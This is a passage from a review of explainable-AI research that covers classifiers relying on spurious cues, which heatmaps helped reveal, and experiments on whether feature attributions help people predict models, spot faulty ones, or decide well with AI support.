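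The heatmap made more difference in this case than in any of the others. The test score could not reveal the fault, because the test photographs had the same tags as the training photographs. Researchers had used the benchmark for years without noticing the tags, until the heatmap drew attention to the corner.

In the same study, the deep network that had looked sound on horses turned out to use a shortcut too. The network needs square images, so its developers had padded rectangular photographs by repeating the border pixels. In photographs of aeroplanes this padding is mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. They found it only after a program sorted the heatmaps into clusters of similar ones, and they confirmed it by changing the padding, which strongly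 affected the output.

### Snow behind the wolves

To test whether people would notice a bad classifier, Ribeiro and colleagues trained one to distinguish wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning saw ten of the classifier's predictions, eight of them correct. The two errors were a husky in snow classified as a wolf and a wolf without snow classified as a husky. The students then saw the same images with LIME explanations and answered the same questions again.

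| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations correctly pointed to the snow, which Ribeiro and colleagues knew was the cause because they had planted it. But almost half the students had already suspected the snow, probably helped by the two mistakes. No comparison group looked at the images twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from a second look. And since every student saw a bad classifier, the experiment can't show whether the same explanations would have made them distrust a good one.

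In the paper's other, more natural example, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort posts from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "atheism". It was right on 94.0% of the test posts, but the explanations of its predictions listed words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On a new collection of web pages about the two subjects, accuracy fell to 57.3%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Training without many of these words lowered accuracy on the original test posts to 88.6% but raised it on the web pages to 69.0%.

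Here the explanations probably revealed something people would otherwise have missed. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, participants in an earlier study had looked at many of the mistakes on these data without noticing the problem, and other researchers had unwittingly published classifiers with the same fault.

### Letters on chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks relied on. The positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from publications and websites, and the negative images from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from a single US hospital. A network could therefore predict the label perfectly from any consistent difference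 between the two collections.

The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain, so DeGrave and colleagues knew something was wrong before they turned to heatmaps. They used a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines, in this case X-rays without COVID-19. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, the edges of the image, and the shoulders.

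To test whether the letters affected the network's predictions, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The swap multiplied the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million and divided the odds for the positive image by about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative image's odds more than the letters did, and none lowered the positive image's odds more. Moving the shoulders of a negative image into the top corners, where they tend to be in positive images, multiplied its odds by about 700. These figures come from individual images, so they show that the effect can be huge but not how large it usually is.

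A second method gave similar results. DeGrave and colleagues trained generative networks to turn negative X-rays into realistic positive ones and vice versa. The networks changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also often added or removed letters and altered the borders.

Testing on the Spanish X-rays had already exposed the failure, and the heatmaps suggested its causes. DeGrave and colleagues argue that testing on new data doesn't always expose a shortcut. Positive and negative patients were positioned differently in the Spanish data too, so a network that used positioning would keep some of its performance there. A heatmap that highlights the shoulders can raise suspicion even when the network scores well on new data.

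Later work found a similar problem in PubMedCLIP, a general-purpose medical model whose output other classifiers can build on. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) examined why the model treated pairs of COVID-19 X-rays as similar. The explanation highlighted text printed on both images. They also trained a COVID-19 classifier on the model's output, using X-rays from the same two collections. Its overall accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%, but it wrongly flagged 40% of the negative images from the web-based collection. Comparing the classifier's results on the two collections would have revealed this failure, but the explanation didn't require knowing where an image came from.

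### A dark edge on the leopards

*Seeing Why* (Tongloy and Jomtarak, November 2026) presents image classifiers designed for quantum and optical hardware. It examines one of them in simulation and reports a fault and its repair. These models are mathematically simple enough that Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree, and a formula gives them exactly. On the maps for leopards, the evidence lay along the top edge of the picture instead of on the animal.

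The leopard photographs had a dark top row, with an average brightness of 50 compared with 150 for the other classes. In the median leopard picture, 89% of the net evidence lay in a two-pixel-wide border that made up 23% of the area. When Tongloy and Jomtarak blanked this border, accuracy on leopards fell to 10%.

Blanking also lowered accuracy on classes other than leopards. Overall accuracy fell from 62% to 47%, and leopards, a tenth of the test pictures, can account for at most 9 of those 15 points. A better test was to trim 4% from every side and retrain the model. The border's share of the leopard evidence then fell to 17%, and the rest moved to the body and legs. Comparing average brightness by class would also have revealed the dark row, but only if someone had thought to do it.

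### Cues without a location

The tag, the snow, the letters and the dark edge each occupy a definite part of the image, so a heatmap can highlight them. It can't single out a cue that is spread over the whole image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". LIME's explanation can't identify the tint as the cue, because it only shows which patches mattered and the tint is in all of them.

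In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) found that a detector for AI-generated product photographs relied largely on traces of compression. The detector scored 0.9999 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the real photographs were WebP files and the generated ones were JPEG files. When the researchers converted the generated images to WebP, the score fell to 0.7254. They discovered the reliance on compression through this conversion, not by looking at a heatmap.

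The first repair converted the generated images before training, but this only replaced one compression cue with another. For generated images in their original format, the retrained detector's median predicted probability of being generated was 0.0004. Performance on original files improved greatly after both classes went through the same final conversion.

Sound recordings can have the same problem. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) describes an earlier finding that a classifier could detect Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from only the silent parts of speech recordings. The classifier probably relied on the recording conditions. Removing the speech revealed this cue, which a map of important moments would not identify because recording conditions affect the whole recording.

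An importance vector can show some diffuse cues if its features are something other than pixels. Kauffmann and colleagues examined a program that finds manufacturing defects by comparing a product's photograph with photographs of flawless ones. Most of the importance in the pixel heatmap fell on the defect, but some was scattered over the background. They then computed importance by spatial frequency, which ranges from broad shading to fine grain, and traced the scattered part mostly to the fine grain. When they resized the images with a method that smooths out fine grain, the share of defects the program missed rose from 4% to 26%. This approach works only if the analyst chooses features in which the cue is visible, and there is no general rule for choosing them.

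### Finds without a count of misses

These cases show that people can find real faults by inspecting explanations, including faults that a good test score hides, but not how often this works. Ten published discoveries could be ten out of twelve faults or ten out of a thousand, because undiscovered faults go unreported. Researchers also have little reason to publish suspicions that turned out to be wrong. Estimating how often inspection misses faults or raises false alarms requires models with planted cues, or controlled studies in which people look for faulty models.

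Some faults would be hard to spot even on an accurate heatmap, because the model uses the wrong property of the right region. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained networks to detect glaucoma from images that showed only the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The AUROC rose from 0.78 to 1.0 when they slightly enlarged the visible area in the images of one class only, so the output depended heavily on the apparent size of the disc. A heatmap centred on the disc would look medically sensible, even though size alone is not a sign of glaucoma.

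False alarms are just as hard to count, because many studies report a suspicious highlight without testing it. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024), the heatmaps highlighted tubes, wires and annotations, which the study describes only as possible shortcuts. *CAMEO* (2026) reports that heatmaps of skin photographs consistently highlighted a ruler in the corner, and attributes this to the explanation method, a variant of Grad-CAM that responds strongly to sharp edges. But it also cites studies in which skin classifiers stayed accurate after researchers removed the lesion from the images, so a classifier might really be using the ruler.

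## Experiments on understanding: can people predict the model?

The researchers who found the copyright tag and the letters on the X-rays knew how such models go wrong. To learn whether importance vectors help anyone else, experimenters need a way to measure understanding. People can wrongly feel that they understand a model, so asking them whether an explanation made it clearer isn't a reliable test.

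Forward simulation is a stricter test because people can fail it. They study some of a model's predictions, usually with explanations, and then have to predict its output for other inputs. With the classifier that calls any animal in snow a wolf, someone who understands this rule will predict "wolf" for a husky in snow, while someone who merely finds the heatmaps convincing may predict "husky". The test measures whether explanations of some predictions help people predict others.

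A related test, counterfactual simulation, concerns changes to a single input. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020), people see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predict the output for an altered copy of the input. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), people alter the input themselves to try to flip the prediction, which is close to looking for recourse. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies counterfactual simulation to language models, comparing feature attributions put into words with the reasons a model gives for its own answer.

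### Passing the test without understanding

People can also do well at forward simulation without understanding the model. The explanation may reveal the model's output, as LIME's does when it displays the predicted probability. If the model is usually right, anyone who can tell a positive film review from a negative one can usually predict its output by giving the true label.

In their forward test, Hase and Bansal explained one set of inputs and tested people on another, so the explanations could not give away the answers. They also chose the test inputs so that the model was right on half and wrong on half, which meant that knowing the true label was no help. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and some of them took part twice. One neural network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another used census records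 to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants studied 16 examples without explanations and predicted the model's outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

Across both kinds of test, LIME raised people's accuracy by 11 points (give or take 9) on the census records, from an average of about 71%, and by 1 point (give or take 10) on the reviews, from about 63%. None of the four other explanation methods clearly changed accuracy on either data set as a whole, although one that showed people a similar known case helped in the counterfactual tests.

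One altered review shows how LIME could fail on text. The original called a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events", and the network classified it as positive. In the altered copy, "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and "devoid" replaced "human", among other changes, and the network classified it as negative. LIME had given every word in the original a weight below 0.04, on top of a starting value of 0.91. A reader relying on these numbers would have expected the altered review to stay positive.

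The gain on the census records is encouraging but not conclusive. Everyone answered first without explanations and then with them, so practice may account for part of the gain. It probably does not account for all of it, since the gains with the other four methods were only 0 to 5 points on the same records. But Hase and Bansal made ten such comparisons, and even if no method had worked at all, there would have been about a 13% chance of at least one result this strong.

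### Huskies, leaves and foxes

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger experiment on images, with 1,150 people recruited online. Each person saw only one kind of explanation, which removed the practice problem. Participants studied five images with the model's predictions, predicted the output for seven new images without any explanation, and repeated this twice. One control group saw no heatmaps. Another saw maps from a program that marks the eye-catching parts of an image without using the model, in case any coloured map would make people pay more attention.

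People predicted a model's output in three tasks. The first used a model that distinguishes huskies from wolves by the background. The second used a model that sorts leaves into two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. The third used a standard image network that often confuses kit foxes with red foxes. For the huskies and the foxes, half of the model's outputs were wrong, so recognising the animal didn't help people predict them. The table gives the percentage of outputs that people predicted correctly, averaged over the three rounds.

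| Heatmap shown while learning | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 75 | 60 |
| Eye-catching parts (not from the model) | 59 | 77 | 56 |
| Input gradient | 66 | 85 | 60 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 80 | 57 |
| Integrated Gradients | 71 | 83 | 59 |
| SmoothGrad | 74 | 85 | 56 |
| Removal of patches | 75 | 83 | 55 |
| Grad-CAM | 82 | 83 | 54 |

Grad-CAM, removal and SmoothGrad significantly helped participants predict the model on the husky images. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients significantly helped on the leaf images, and no method helped on the fox images. The husky result is strong evidence that lay people can learn a model's rule from heatmaps, because participants had to apply the rule to new images without heatmaps.

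Colin and colleagues then checked whether more faithful methods were more useful. They scored faithfulness with the deletion test and found that it had little relation to usefulness. On the tasks where heatmaps helped, the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores.

The researchers suggest that the heatmaps failed on the fox task because they show where the evidence is but not what it is. If a heatmap highlights the ears, a user still has to work out whether pointed or rounded ears count towards a red fox. To test this explanation, the researchers measured how similar the highlighted regions looked in the two classes. The heatmaps helped less when these regions looked more alike, and in the fox task they looked very alike for every method. The explanation fits what heatmaps can and can't display, but three tasks are too few to establish it because the fox task differed from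 the others in many ways.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, also compared automatic scores with human performance, but in a different task. Their 320 lay participants saw a photograph with the model's label and its confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw a heatmap. The scores measured whether the heatmap fell inside a box drawn by hand around the object, which tests location rather than faithfulness. For Grad-CAM on everyday objects, the scores' correlation with participants' accuracy was at most 0.22. In the other cases it was between −0.12 and 0.07.

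Heatmaps made little difference to accuracy on everyday objects. On a mix of ordinary photographs and ones altered to fool the model, people were right 72.4% of the time with the model's confidence alone, 72.6% with Grad-CAM, and 72.1% with a map that marked the most conspicuous object without using the classifier. Showing three similar images from the training data raised accuracy to 76.1%. But on dog breeds, which most participants didn't know well, the similar images lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 57.2%.

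### Why images are a poor test

Nguyen and colleagues noticed that people often judged a label correctly even when the heatmap missed the object, because they could see it for themselves. When people can do a task by eye, the quality of the map should have little effect on their performance, even if it matters a great deal in other tasks.

Colin and colleagues chose images on which the model is wrong half the time, so participants can't score well by relying on their own knowledge. But they can still use it. For example, a participant who can't help seeing a husky has to overrule that impression to answer "wolf".

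The scores are also a problem because the deletion test can rank methods quite differently from the known answer, as Zhang and colleagues found with their hand-built networks. Colin and colleagues' result could therefore mean that faithfulness doesn't help people, or only that the deletion test measures it badly. The heatmaps in Colin and colleagues' study also differed in ways other than faithfulness. For instance, Grad-CAM's maps are smooth blobs, while the plain gradient's are speckled.

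### Explanations that are 55% to 100% correct

Baer, Zhang and colleagues removed most of these difficulties in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by inventing both the data and the classifier. Each input was a wandering line of 200 points with no labels on its axes. They added a 30-point peak (class A) or valley (class B) somewhere along the line. The line already had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so nobody could pick out the added one by eye.

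A heatmap over the line highlighted the important stretch. It didn't reveal the class, because peaks and valleys were equally likely anywhere. To make an explanation less correct, the experimenters moved the highlighted region sideways. In the 70% condition, for example, it covered 70% of the important stretch and also part of the line that was irrelevant. The heatmaps looked equally convincing in every condition.

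The study randomly assigned each of the 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, to one of four levels of correctness. Participants made 20 practice predictions and learned the classifier's answer after each one. They then made 20 test predictions with heatmaps but no feedback. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. Afterwards, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used.

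| Correctness of the heatmap | Participants | Average accuracy | Described the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was 15 points lower with 70% correct heatmaps than with fully correct ones (95% confidence interval 7 to 22 points). This is the clearest evidence so far that people understand a model less well when its explanations are less correct. Because the experimenters set the correctness, the result doesn't depend on a doubtful score or on differences in how the maps looked.

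The average was 7 points lower at 85% correctness than at 100%, but the interval ran from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 2. A developer therefore can't tell from this experiment whether a small loss of correctness matters.

Between 70% and 55%, accuracy hardly changed, and the data rule out a further drop of 10 points or more. Baer and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a threshold below which further errors make no difference. A simpler reading is that accuracy could barely fall further, since 54.4% is close to guessing. The estimated losses from 100% to 85% and from 85% to 70% were 7 and 8 points, which would fit a steady decline that stops at chance just as well.

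Of the 51 participants who saw fully correct heatmaps, only 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test cases right. Luck can't explain these scores, because someone who guesses will do that well less than 1% of the time. Many of the others stayed near chance, although the rule was simple and the heatmap highlighted the evidence. Some participants may have paid attention only to the colours. When asked for the AI's pattern, 23 people across all four groups described only the highlighted areas and didn't mention the line underneath.

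Of the 23 participants who predicted well from correct heatmaps, 12 described the right rule, 9 described a wrong one and 2 reported no pattern. So almost half couldn't say what they were responding to. They may have learned to recognise the highlighted shape without being able to describe it, as people often do with faces. The difference between predicting the model and describing its rule matters if the user has to explain the model to someone else, such as a rejected customer.

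The experiment had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether a 70% correct map is worse than none. It also tested only one kind of error, a highlight shifted sideways. A real importance vector may instead have errors spread over the whole input or miss a second relevant region, and people might cope with those errors better or worse.

### Feeling that one understands

The participants also rated their own understanding. In the group with fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 40% in the 70% group and 37% in the 55% group, although nobody in either of those two groups got more than 15 of the 20 test cases right.

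Among people who saw fully correct heatmaps, those who gave higher ratings tended to predict somewhat better, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.43 depending on the question. With less correct heatmaps, most of the correlations were close to zero. The ratings were also uninformative among people who saw correct heatmaps but predicted poorly. A developer who relied on the ratings would be misled mainly about the users who had not understood. These comparisons were exploratory and the groups were small, so the exact figures may not replicate.

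Hase and Bansal had found a similar gap. Their participants rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME got the highest average rating on both data sets, 4.8 for the reviews and 5.4 for the census records, but it clearly improved predictions only on the census records. Participants also did not predict a case better when they had rated its explanation higher. On the reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −3 and +5 points. There could therefore be a modest link, but not one strong enough for ratings to replace a test of prediction.

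### How people reason from bars

Accuracy alone doesn't show how people use an importance vector. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) first asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting a model's output from tables with five features, such as a wine's alcohol and acidity. Some saw signed bars, coloured by the class each feature counted towards. Others saw plain importance bars, which showed how much each feature had supported the prediction but not the predicted class.

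With signed bars, everyone compared the total length of the bars on the two sides, often looking only at the longest. With plain bars, people used several strategies:

- Some looked at the features with the longest bars and tried to remember earlier cases with similar values.
- Some guessed from experience which class each feature pointed to, and then added up the bars.
- Some looked for patterns in the bars alone, for example predicting one type of wine whenever the bar for vinegar taint was longer than the bar for alcohol. This ignores the wine's actual values and often fails.
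- Some gave up on the bars and followed whichever features had seemed to matter in general, as people without explanations did.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues turned each strategy into a small computer model with limits on memory. For adding up, the probability that a person chooses class 1 is

P(class 1) = σ(ζ · Σ aᵣ yᵣ),

where aᵣ is the length of the bar for feature r, and yᵣ is +1 or −1 depending on the class the person thinks it points to. The function σ turns the total into a probability, in the same way as in the flu model, and ζ sets how strongly the person reacts to it. With signed bars, the display supplies yᵣ. With plain bars, people have to recall it from earlier cases, and may recall it wrongly.

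Another 335 people did the task online, each with one of three data sets. One group never saw any bars. Everyone else learned from bars and was tested both with and without them. The table shows the percentage of the model's outputs that participants predicted correctly.

| Learning and test | Income | Forest type | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bars at any time | 68 | 58 | 61 |
| Plain bars, removed for the test | 74 | 59 | 69 |
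| Plain bars, visible in the test | 80 | 62 | 65 |
| Signed bars, removed for the test | 80 | 57 | 67 |
| Signed bars, visible in the test | 86 | 95 | 84 |

The high scores in the last row are weak evidence of understanding. On the forest data, the bars were SHAP values, which add up to the model's output minus its average output. Anyone can largely work out the model's prediction by comparing the red bars with the blue ones, without knowing how elevation or distance to water affects it. Hase and Bansal had tried to prevent this leak.

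The scores without bars are more informative, because they depend on what people had learned. Bin Rawshan and colleagues report that people who had trained with explanations generally did better than those who had never seen any. Their separate tests for each data set support this only weakly, since just one of the six comparisons was statistically significant (plain bars on the wine data). On the forest data, people who had learned from signed bars predicted 95% of the outputs with the bars in view and 57% without them, which was no better than people who had never seen an explanation.

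The strategy models assigned a typical probability of 63% to the answers participants chose in the group without bars, 68% with plain bars and 73% with signed bars. For the best of three general-purpose learning programs, fitted to the same answers, the figures were 56%, 55% and 65%. But the strategy models have more adjustable settings, and each session supplied only 18 answers. On a standard measure that penalises extra settings, the strategy models' lead nearly disappears for people without bars or with plain bars, and two of the three programs do better for signed bars. Pure guessing, which has no settings, would score about as well as the strategy models on that measure. So the fit is only weak evidence that a particular person used a particular strategy, and the interviews are better evidence that these strategies exist.

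Many heatmaps drop the sign, as plain bars do, so a viewer has to remember or guess the direction of each effect. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that discarding negative values may make heatmaps harder to interpret, though they tested only tables.

### Spotting a defective model

Some users, such as a company's tester, may only have to decide whether a model is fit for use, not predict its individual outputs. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as testers for a firm that sells dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw photographs, the predicted breeds and heatmaps from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. They rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the model for sale, and gave their reason.

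One model was sound, and four had a defect. The experimenters had trained one of the four on wrong labels, replaced some of another's weights with random numbers, and tested a third on breeds it had never learned. Participants rejected these three, mostly because the predicted breeds were wrong and rarely because of the heatmaps. This was sensible, because anyone who knows the breeds can spot a wrong prediction, and Adebayo and colleagues found in a separate test that wrong training labels barely changed the heatmaps.

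The fourth defective model had learned to recognise breeds by their backgrounds, such as a bamboo forest or a canyon. A heatmap should be most useful for this kind of fault. Most participants said the map failed to highlight the part of the image they expected. The median rating was 2 with the gradient and with SmoothGrad, compared with 4 for the sound model. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both models. Opinions varied widely, and some people still recommended the defective model.

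Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people fail to identify defective models from heatmaps and rely on the predictions instead. This is slightly too strong for the background model, since testers gave it clearly lower ratings with two of the three kinds of heatmap. But no group judged the models without heatmaps, so we don't know how much the heatmaps contributed. They also point out that dog breeds are familiar. Testers who couldn't tell whether a label was right, as with most medical scans, might rely more on the heatmap.

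A follow-up, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), examined what testers have to know beforehand. It randomly assigned practitioners to two groups and told only one that the model might be using a misleading cue. The study concludes that explanations can reveal reliance on a visible cue if the practitioner already knows what the cue is, but don't reliably expose an unknown one.

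This seems to conflict with the husky experiment, in which lay people worked out the role of the background from heatmaps without a hint. The difference may be that half of the predictions they studied were wrong, which gave them a reason to look past the animal. A tester whose model gets nearly every example right has no such reason, and may see a highlighted patch of snow without suspecting a problem.

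## Experiments on decisions and trust

Factory inspectors and loan officers see a model's output and seldom have to predict it. Their task is to decide the case correctly, so an explanation is useful to them if it helps them decide when to accept the output and when to overrule it.

The standard test randomly assigns people to three groups: one decides alone, an AI-only group also sees the model's prediction, and the third sees the same prediction with an explanation. Suppose the groups get 70%, 78% and 79% of the cases right. A study without the AI-only group would report a nine-point gain for explained AI, although eight of those points came from the prediction. Only the comparison between the AI-only group and the third group isolates the effect of the explanation, because nothing else differs between them.

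Any coloured map might make people look more carefully, so even this comparison doesn't show that the explanation's content matters. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also tested a map made without the classifier.

### Trust and warranted trust

Researchers often measure trust with a questionnaire, but a user can trust a model too much. Trust is warranted if it rises when the model is right and falls when it is wrong. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) calls the matching behaviour appropriate reliance, where a user follows the model when it is likely to be right but not when it is likely to be wrong. Accepting a wrong output is called overreliance.

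An explanation can raise accuracy without making trust any more warranted. For yes-or-no decisions, let a be the share of cases in which the model is right. Let G be the rise in the share of right outputs that people accept, and L the rise in the share of wrong outputs that they accept. Then

change in accuracy = a·G − (1 − a)·L.

If an explanation makes people accept both correct and incorrect outputs 10 percentage points more often, the accuracy of their decisions rises by 9 points when the model is right 95% of the time and stays the same when it is right half the time. In neither case have people become better at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones. To measure whether an explanation improves that ability, an experimenter has to report the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect outputs separately.

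### The average over 33 studies

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026; XAI is short for explainable AI) combined 33 studies from 27 articles. In every study, people's decisions were scored as right or wrong, and each person saw only one kind of support. The comparison of explained AI with no support covers about 4,600 people, and the comparison of explained AI with the AI-only condition covers about 7,700.

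| Explained AI compared with | Standardized effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI-only, all studies | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| AI-only, low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| AI-only, some concerns about bias | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| AI-only, high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| AI-only, feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
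| AI-only, similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| AI-only, counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

A standardized effect is the difference in average accuracy between two groups, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much accuracy varies from person to person. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.52 is about five points and an effect of 0.09 is about one point.

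These effect sizes can also be expressed as the chance that a random person from one group is more accurate than a random person from the other. If accuracy follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.52 means that someone using AI with explanations beats someone working unaided 64% of the time. An effect of 0.09 means that someone using AI with explanations beats someone using AI alone 52.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

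An experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small, and most experiments have far fewer. A single small experiment that finds no significant effect is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is useless.

Haag concludes that most of the gain over unaided decisions comes from the AI's predictions. This seems right, but subtracting 0.09 from 0.52 would not give the exact share because the two averages come from partly different studies.

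The small remaining gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from unclear randomization or from excluding participants after assignment. The effect was largest in the four studies at high risk. Without them, the overall effect falls to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15. The result for the studies with some concerns is uncertain, because the reported p-value of 0.02 conflicts with an interval that appears to include zero. Four studies are too few to prove that poor methods caused the larger effect, and their tasks may also have differed. But the 17 studies at low risk are the best evidence, and they are compatible with anything from a slight loss to a small gain.

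Feature attributions were the only type of explanation with a significant effect of its own. This doesn't show that they work better than the other types, because the differences between types were not significant (p = 0.49) and the intervals for examples and counterfactuals were wide.

Explanations seem to make little difference in most of these experiments and a considerable difference in a few. When Haag removed five unusual results from the AI-only comparison, the average effect barely changed, at 0.10, but the share of the variation between results that chance could not explain fell from 50% to 15%.

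### Heatmaps on a production line

Two experiments with professionals in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) found effects well above the average. In the first, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. Every worker saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and a quality score from the model. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of suspected defects. In the second, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, 7 of which showed lesions, again with or without a heatmap.

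The table gives percentages. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on faulty cases and the accuracy on faultless ones.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6 | 96.3 | 79.1 | 83.8 |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0 | 93.0 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| Right outputs accepted | 93.5 | 98.6 | 72.4 | 82.1 |
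| Wrong outputs overruled | 86.4 | 96.9 | 57.7 | 50.8 |

The gains in balanced accuracy correspond to standardized effects of about 1.0 for the workers and 0.5 for the radiologists. Both experiments had an AI-only condition, and Senoner and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance, so the results are strong evidence that heatmaps can help people at work.

The workers' trust also became more warranted, since they accepted more right outputs and fewer wrong ones. The evidence about wrong outputs comes from very few images. The model's published detection rates imply that it was wrong about only 5 of the 200 boards, so the workers overruled it in 126 of 130 decisions about those boards with heatmaps and in 95 of 110 without. By the formula above, almost all of their improvement came from accepting right outputs. Without heatmaps, they did worse than the model alone, which scored 95.6%.

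With heatmaps, the radiologists accepted more of the model's correct outputs and slightly more of its wrong ones. Their improvement came entirely from X-rays without lesions, of which they wrongly flagged about 32% without heatmaps and 23% with them. The model had correctly cleared 40 of these 43 X-rays, so the heatmaps may just have reassured the radiologists. The increase in accepted errors is small and is based on only five wrong outputs, so it doesn't establish harm, but it isn't a sign of more warranted trust either.

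Senoner and colleagues argue that the heatmap adds no information to the model's prediction, since the score is the same in both groups. But a worker can infer from a score of 40 only that something is probably wrong with the board, while the heatmap also marks where. The factory's heatmaps highlighted deviations from a faultless board, so they were closer to a map of suspected defects than to an account of what the model relied on. A plain box around the suspected defect might have helped as much.

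### Incomes and biographies

Chen and colleagues found the opposite pattern with feature explanations for tables and text. They recruited 26 people, most of them experienced with machine learning. Half of the participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the others guessed a person's profession from an online biography. Each participant decided 16 cases alone, then again with the model's prediction. Eight of the predictions came with a LIME explanation, and the other eight came with the two most similar people in the training data, including the model's predictions and the true answers for those people.

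The model was right on 10 of the 16 cases. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions, counted from the published results.

| | Income, model right | Income, model wrong | Biography, model right | Biography, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 73 | 41 | 68 | 47 |
| Prediction with LIME | 86 | 18 | 89 | 23 |
| Prediction with similar people | 91 | 38 | 85 | 49 |

With LIME explanations, people did better when the model was right and much worse when it was wrong. Over all cases, their accuracy hardly changed on income (61.1% to 60.6%) and rose on biographies (60.0% to 64.4%).

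Chen and colleagues' experiment had no condition in which people saw only the AI's prediction, so it can't show whether LIME caused the wrong answers. The predictions alone might have misled people just as often. Chen and colleagues cite four earlier studies in which people followed a wrong model more readily with feature explanations than with predictions alone. They call their own numerical results exploratory.

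The comparison between LIME and the display of similar people is fairer, because participants saw a prediction in both cases and the order was random. Participants overruled wrong predictions more often when they saw similar people. But this display also included true answers, which the LIME display lacked. When the model had been wrong about both similar people, participants had a good reason to distrust its prediction about the person they were judging. The benefit may therefore come from evidence about the model's mistakes, which a list of feature weights doesn't contain.

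The participants thought aloud, and their remarks help explain the overreliance. In eight of the income decisions with LIME, people switched from a correct answer to the model's wrong one. In five of these, they said they had little idea of the answer and deferred to the model. In the other three, they agreed with the explanation after considering only some of the features. People made ten such switches with biographies. In four of these, they disagreed with the explanation, for instance because they found the highlighted words meaningless, but followed the model anyway. One participant complained that the coloured words made them "think less".

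### Car prices and reported trust

A larger experiment, published in June 2026, did include an AI-only condition. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether each of 12 cars would sell for more than $15,000. Participants could change their first judgement after seeing the model's prediction, and 102 of them also saw SHAP values for a few features. The model was normally right 98% of the time, but the experimenters altered some inputs so that it was right on only half of the cars.

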